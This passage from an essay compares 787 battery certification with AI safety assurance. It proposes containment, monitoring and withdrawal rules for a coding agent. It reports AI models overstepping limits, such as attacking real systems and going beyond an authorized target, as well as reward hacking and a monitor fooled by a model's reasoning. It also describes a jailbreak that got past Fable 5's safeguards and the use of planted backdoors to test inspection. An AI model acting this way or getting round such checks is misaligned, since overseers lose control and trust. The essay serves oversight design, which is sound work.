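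Some of the conditions would matter less if the root cause were known. If Boeing had proved that a particular welding machine was responsible, it could have replaced the machine, withdrawn the affected cells, and relied less on the enclosure. As long as the cause is unknown, the enclosure has to contain every failure, and the approval should last only while it does.

### The barrier around the coding agent

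The company can work out the limit on harm from the coding agent by looking at how fast it can restore data. Suppose its backup system restores two terabytes an hour and its recovery requirement allows four hours. The system can restore eight terabytes in that time, so no account that the agent uses should be able to change more than that. The company would divide its servers into groups of at most eight terabytes and give the agent a separate account for each group.

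This limit holds only if one group fails at a time. Every copy of the agent runs on the same model, just as both batteries on a 787 were the same design. A bad update or a malicious file that reached all the servers could cause the same mistake in five groups at once, and restoring 40 terabytes would take 20 hours. The company should deploy each new version of the model to one group first and wait before deploying it to the others.

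The recovery drill provides a test against a real failure, but the company may run it only a few times a year. Between drills, a small program could use the agent's accounts every hour to try to open the backups. If it succeeded, it would raise an alarm and suspend the agent. This would catch a permissions change that an administrator had forgotten about within an hour, whereas Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for months.

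To keep the barrier independent, people rather than the agent should maintain the backup system and the monitor, on machines that none of the agent's accounts can access. This gives up some of the agent's benefit, since it could probably do that maintenance more cheaply. The shutdown control also has to work when the agent's servers fail.

The monitor should check the stored data as well as the agent's reports. Free disk space would be a poor measure, because an agent can corrupt a record without changing its size. One direct method is to mix invented customer records in with the real ones and raise an alarm if any of them changes. If 1 record in 1,000 is a decoy and the agent damages records at random, it has about a 5% chance of missing every decoy after damaging 3,000 records. Real damage is more likely to be concentrated in one folder, so each folder needs its own decoys. The monitor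 should also send a signal every minute while it is running, so that operators can tell whether a lack of alarms means it has found no damage or has stopped working.

While the agent is new, the company still has administrators who can take over from it, but it may not keep them. If 1 task in 1,000 is urgent, the agent handles 1,000 urgent tasks a day. An administrator can do 10 a day, so the company would need 100 administrators to take over the urgent tasks. If it had dismissed most of them, it would find it very hard to shut the agent down, even with good reason. Before it approves the agent, the company should decide how many administrators to keep, and they should regularly do some of the work so that they remain able to do it.

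Restoring the servers after an incident could destroy the evidence, much as the heat did in the Boston battery fire. The company should first copy the damaged servers, the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, and store the copies where the agent cannot reach them. The time this takes counts toward the four hours.

Software investigators have an advantage over battery investigators because they can rerun the failure. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence given to them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorized. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable.

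The company could do the same on a copy of its servers. For each change testers make, it would restart the agent 100 times from just before the deletion. If the agent stops deleting the folder once it has a clearer name, the agent had probably misread the name. If it stops when testers free up disk space, the folder had probably been in the way. If it stops when they remove a suspicious file, a hidden command in that file probably caused the deletion. If none of the changes makes a difference, the company has to keep looking. It also needs the exact version of the model that failed, so its contract should require the developer to keep old versions available.

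Finally, the company has to decide when it would withdraw its approval. A single failure of the barrier should be enough. If the agent reaches the backups, destroys records that the company cannot restore, or causes damage that the monitor does not detect, the company should revoke the agent's access to all live servers the same day.

Contained failures need a different rule. If the agent damages data in 1 in 10 million tasks, the company should expect about three incidents a month and up to 12 hours of recovery work, which it may decide to accept. At that rate, eight or more incidents would occur by chance in only about 1% of months, so an eighth incident in a month is a good reason to suspend the agent's permission to delete. This monthly count would catch a gradual rise that the limit of two failures in one day might miss.

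The administrator on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, and should do so if an alert remains unexplained after 30 minutes. Before the agent's access is restored, the company should repeat the recovery drill, and the independent reviewer should agree that the barrier would have contained even a worse failure.

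## Where the comparison between batteries and AI models breaks down

The comparison is weakest when a certifier wants to rely on containment. A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, and an airline can ground its aircraft. The harm a general-purpose model could cause has no physical limit, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Testing is easier for AI, because a developer can run the same model thousands of times without destroying it. John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators judge dangerous technologies, argues that airliners are safe mostly because their designs change slowly and stay in service for a long time. AI designs change quickly, so they may not become safe in the same way.

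### The limit on possible harm

A battery can release only the electrical energy it stores and the heat from burning its own materials. Engineers could therefore design the 787's enclosure for a worst case, but a general-purpose model has no such limit on the harm it can cause. One customer may use it to write memos and another to attack a power grid, so the worst case depends on the systems each customer can reach.

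Developers set capability thresholds for the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares these dangers to what aviation calls particular risks, which are single events with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. The paper notes that the dangers are not hazards or failure modes in the safety engineer's sense, and that a model able to speed up AI research could worsen the other dangers at the same time. An approver therefore can't find the worst case by looking at each danger separately.

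This seriously weakens the argument for releasing a general-purpose model behind a barrier while its failures remain unexplained. It matters much less for the coding agent, because the company can set the limit itself by giving each account access to no more data than the company can restore in time. But a careless administrator can raise that limit by granting the agent more access, whereas the amount of energy a battery can hold is fixed when it is built.

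### Faults that every copy shares

A stray metal particle may end up in one battery cell and not in the next. Driving a nail into a cell destroys it, so GS Yuasa could never run that test on a cell that would fly, and testing one cell doesn't show whether another contains a particle. All copies of an AI model, however, have the same weights, so a developer can test one copy and apply the result to every other copy with the same setup.

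Redundancy is less useful when AI agents share the same weights. If a second agent must approve every deletion, and each agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 task in 100, independent mistakes would coincide in 1 task in 10,000, or 100 times a day at 1 million tasks a day. If the second agent is a copy that always makes the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10,000 times a day. Language models are partly random, so the real figure would probably lie between the two. Safety engineers call the failure of redundant parts for a shared reason a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the idea to judge how strong AI safeguards are. A developer that uses versions of one model to filter requests, write answers and monitor behavior may have fewer layers of protection than it thinks.

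The defect that started the Boston fire was probably limited to one cell, but every 787 battery lacked adequate protection against a failure spreading from cell to cell. The battery case is therefore closer to the AI case than it first appears, and its lesson about writing requirements for the whole design applies at least as strongly to AI.

### People who search for failures

Unlike a battery, some AI models can recognize when they are being tested. AI models also face attackers who deliberately search for requests that make them fail. Engineers can reasonably treat the combinations of temperature and current that would set a 787 battery on fire as chance events, because nobody is looking for them. But a request that makes up one in a billion of ordinary users' requests could be the only one an attacker sends, so an average failure rate would be a poor guide to how often a model fails under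 attack.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how hard it is to test against this. The model is a version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Before the launch, the company, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Soon afterward, the government learned of a narrower technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic considered the results minor and said other public models could find the same flaws.

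The company then trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. A protection that stopped 99% of battery fires would cut their number by a factor of 100, but a filter with the same success rate is less effective against a person who can try again. If the filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker first.

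Where attackers matter, numerical claims about rare failures are therefore weaker for AI than for batteries, and limits on what a successful attack can reach are more valuable. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so an approver should ask what would happen if someone did.

### A design that keeps changing

Every 787 had to match the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing could not simply swap in a better battery. But an AI developer can change a system's weights, filters, instructions or tools at any time. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November, while Boeing's certificate took more than eight years.

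McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have traditionally treated the decision to deploy as the critical one and given later updates less scrutiny. They think AI safety frameworks must account for much faster development and for users who adapt a model after its release. A one-time certificate would therefore suit AI poorly. Traceability becomes more useful, because a company that has recorded which tests support which assumptions can work out which tests to repeat after each change.

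For the coding agent, repeating the 1,600 difficult test runs takes minutes, but collecting a clean record of 30 million tasks takes a month. If the developer replaced the model every month, the company's evidence would be out of date as soon as the company finished collecting it. The company could keep one version for a year, but it would then miss improvements, including some that make the agent safer.

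### A defined use and something to fall back on

The 787's batteries had only a few functions, and Boeing knew all of them. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where its customers will use it. This makes even much simpler products hard to assess. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat motor for electric cars, which one of them had advised on. A car might have one motor on each wheel, one on the rear axle and two in front, or motors only at the back. They found it harder to cover every arrangement than to analyze one actual car. A model has far more possible arrangements than a motor, so the developer's analysis cannot replace one by the company using the model. The lesson about finding hazards still applies to that company, because it knows its own servers.

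The FAA could also compare lithium-ion batteries with the nickel-cadmium batteries that airliners already carried, and it wanted the new ones to be as safe. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar comparison for AI in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They want evaluators to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Anthropic argued this way in June when it compared Fable 5 with other public models.

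This method is weak because its baseline changes with each new model. If regulators allowed each model to be 20% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor would be about six times as risky as the original. Nickel-cadmium batteries also had a long service record, whereas the previous AI model may be only a few months old. An older model is still useful as a fallback. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The company with the coding agent can fall back on human administrators, provided it keeps enough of them.

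### Grounding, withdrawal and open weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls, faster than airlines can ground a fleet. The US directive of June 12, 2026, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and barred even the company's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 that evening. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order, whereas the 787 was grounded for about three months.

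The speed of this withdrawal supports the rule that an approval should state what will end it, but the way the government made the decision does not. The FAA's 2013 order specified what airlines had to modify, whereas the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the administration of punishing the company, while others said Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous. A withdrawal can also be partial. In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

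Nobody can withdraw a model after its developer has published the weights. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note that attackers can also remove its safeguards, so they want government evaluators to develop tests for open models that account for the possibility that safeguards fail. The NTSB similarly asked for battery tests that begin with a cell already in thermal runaway. The containment lesson mostly does not apply to open models, because whoever approves one cannot rely on filters, account bans or a later recall.

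In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting releases would buy a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, by securing hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic biology. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* also concludes that managing misuse of open models means dealing with its effects. In battery terms, this approach puts the barrier around the possible victims because no one can reliably contain the model.

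A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software makers used early access to Mythos to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, and that a few weeks might have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, so a short delay helps less against biological threats, and preparation has to start before a dangerous model exists. The two sides disagree about restricting models but agree on much of this preparation.

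One advantage of open weights is that a company that needs a stable agent can keep running the exact version it tested. Neither the developer nor a government order can suddenly make that version unavailable.

### Better records and faster repairs

Unlike the 787's monitoring boards, which had no permanent memory, a company's servers can keep a record of every command its agent runs and every file it changes. But storing these records costs money, and customers may not want a developer to have them. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy is costly. Slow damage could go unnoticed for more than 30 days, so the company running the agent should keep its own records.

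Developers can also repair software faster than Boeing could modify a battery. Fable 5 was available again with its new filter in under three weeks. Quick repairs limit how long a known fault can do harm, but they leave less time for testing. A bad update can also reach every user just as quickly, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did in 2025.

### How far inspection can support a safety claim

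Researchers can read every number in a model, watch its internal activity as it answers a request, and change part of that activity to see what happens. Using this access to explain a model's behavior is called interpretability. No one had comparable access to a working battery cell. But access doesn't guarantee understanding, just as GS Yuasa's X-rays of its finished cells could still miss small defects.

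The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is the easiest thing to inspect. McDermid and colleagues report that OpenAI read the reasoning of its o1 model and found new cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Inspection can reveal faults that a tester who saw only the answers might miss, but it can also mislead, as it did when a monitor accepted Mythos 5's written belief that nothing around it was real.

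Finding a fault is much easier than showing that there are none. Anthropic identified biased reasoning in the models that had attacked real systems, but did not identify its root cause. An approver should therefore give more weight to "we found this problem" than to "we looked and found nothing," unless the inspectors can show how often they miss problems.

A developer could measure how often inspectors miss faults by planting some. Suppose it trains 20 copies of a coding agent to delete other departments' data under some secret condition, mixes them with normal copies, and asks inspectors to pick out the bad ones. The inspectors find 18, a miss rate of 10%, and flag none of the normal copies. If an approver initially thought the real agent had a 10% chance of having such a fault, an inspection that finds nothing should lower that to about 1%. But with only 20 planted faults, the true miss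 rate could be as high as about 30%, in which case the chance would fall only to about 3%.

That would be useful evidence, but it would not show that the agent destroys data less than once in a million tasks. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arose by accident in training. Inspection is most useful for suggesting what to test and helping to explain failures, but it cannot yet replace tests or containment.

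### Why airliners are reliable

All these comparisons assume that aviation's approval process is worth copying. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) accepts that airliners are extremely reliable but rejects the usual explanation of why. He argues that the tests and calculations the FAA presents as the basis for its approvals could never justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

His main reason is what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they have thought of everything that matters. The FAA's testers check whether an engine can survive hitting birds by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many to fire and at what speed. GS Yuasa's nail test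 had the same problem, since no one knew in 2006 that a ground wire might matter.

On this reasoning, the FAA's predictions should often be wrong, yet the service records of most airliners match them. Downer explains this by arguing that the FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, checks that the design changes will not make things worse, and assumes that the new type will do about as well, rather than really predicting its performance. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

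Slow change also lets manufacturers learn from accidents. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had concentrated stress in the metal, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons tend to be specific, so a radically new design would make many of them useless.

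Concorde was such a design, and Downer uses it to test his argument. Only 14 of these supersonic airliners entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. With only one crash, the true rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. Downer also cites an estimate that a person could take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years before having an even chance of dying in a crash, which works out to a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. That estimate measures a passenger's risk of death rather than the rate of fatal crashes, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, Concorde looks worse across the whole range, although one crash is not enough to establish that its novelty was to blame.

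The 787's battery fits Downer's account well. It departed from earlier designs in an otherwise cautious industry, and the FAA needed special conditions because it had no service record to rely on. GS Yuasa estimated the battery's reliability from experience, as Downer thinks the FAA really does, but GS Yuasa's experience was with industrial cells in different conditions. In a December 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, the engineer Matthew Squair connected the NTSB's findings to Downer's idea of an "epistemic accident," one that happens because engineers reasonably believed something false.

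Boeing could have known, though, that runaway can spread between battery cells. Car-battery researchers had already seen it happen, and the nail tests of 2013 and 2014 reproduced it within a few attempts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer separates accidents that come from reasonable mistakes from avoidable ones, such as the apparently missing bolts that let a panel fall off a 737 MAX in flight. The battery failure falls between the two. Downer shows that tests cannot establish extreme reliability, but that does not excuse omitting a test of a known danger.

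### What Downer's argument implies for AI

AI systems gain experience far faster than aircraft do. By the rule of three, a service that handled 1 billion requests a day without a failure would need three days to support a claim that it fails less than once per billion requests. A fleet of airliners would need centuries to support the same claim per flight hour. But most requests give an AI system no opportunity to cause serious harm, and many failures go unnoticed, so the number of requests greatly overstates the relevant experience.

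A larger problem is that each new model makes experience with the old one less useful. The company with the coding agent could imitate the airlines by waiting until a version had been used for six months on less important work elsewhere. But waiting may mean staying with a less safe model, which is rarely a concern in aviation. In Anthropic's simulation, for example, Mythos 5.1 was safer than Mythos 5.

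AI also lacks some of the institutions that used crashes to make aircraft safer. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft, while OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI investigated their own incidents in 2026. Learning from failure is also acceptable only when people can survive the failures. It may work when a company loses records it can restore, but not when a model helps someone start a pandemic.

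Downer compares aircraft with nuclear reactors, which have neither stable designs nor much service history. In 2011 there were only about 400 commercial reactors, in many different designs. Since nobody can reliably calculate how likely a meltdown is, he wants governments to study its consequences again, plan larger evacuations and reconsider building several reactors side by side. In design stability and service history, new AI models resemble reactors more than airliners. The part of the 787 case that best applies to AI is therefore the preparation for a failure that people had thought they could rule out.

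*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defends the numerical risk limits of established industries and objects that AI companies and governments are using a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning those limits. It may be right to keep a strict limit as a statement of how much risk society will accept, but if Downer is correct, a developer with a new kind of model will be unable to show before release that the model meets a limit like aviation's.

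### Assessing the whole system

Many safety engineers think their methods transfer to AI, as long as the assessment covers the whole system in the place where people will use it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It combines arguments about ethics, the wider system and the models inside it, including any general-purpose model.

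Each part is supposed to inform the others. One example is an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors identify a clinical danger, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers then penalize the model for such recommendations in training, and the safety case links this penalty to the danger. For the coding agent, the ethics argument would cover whether the departments whose records are at risk have accepted that risk. The system argument would cover permissions, monitoring and backups, and the developer's evaluations would supply only the part about the model.

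A broad safety case resembles the table of assumptions that could have helped Boeing, and it treats the developer's evidence as one part of a larger argument. But it doesn't guarantee safety. The review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, cited by Habli and colleagues, showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

Supporters of this approach also explain aviation's success differently from Downer. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft systems are safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because nothing crashed in testing. McDermid and colleagues add that traditional methods have kept working through large technical changes, such as the introduction of composite materials in aircraft. Downer would reply that composites had decades of military service first. Both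 explanations are probably partly true, since many of those careful decisions draw on lessons from earlier crashes. An AI developer that copies the process will not get those lessons, so the same procedures will probably give less assurance at first.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is useful only if the question specifies where and how the model will be used. Their example in the AI Snake Oil essay is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email can look like an ordinary message about a work deadline, and the model has no access to what is behind the link, so it could rule out phishing only by refusing to write any emails.

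The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse and applies its argument less strongly to accidents. It also exempts content that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children. But the coding agent has a similar difficulty with context. Deleting a folder called "tmp_old" may be what a user needs or a disaster, and nothing in the model's weights determines which, so the agent has to find out who owns the folder.

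*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but objects to their general rule. Some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so choosing between them takes judgment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports a related argument that developers can prevent some harmful outputs most efficiently by acting on the model before anyone builds products on it. It finds many of the criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the dispute. Open weights are another reason to examine the model itself, because if users can remove every external safeguard, an approver most needs to know what the model can do without them.

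Test results support the view that both the model and the system around it matter. In OpenAI's scope test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorized target and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the sepsis experiment, some models did much worse in a team than alone. Similarly, the chemistry of a battery cell affects how violently it fails, and its temperature and wiring help determine whether the failure spreads.

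The company can therefore use a developer's evaluations to reject models early. An agent that goes beyond its assigned task in half of all tests is a poor candidate for live servers, however good the backups are. If a model passes, the company can then test it itself on a copy of the servers where it will work.
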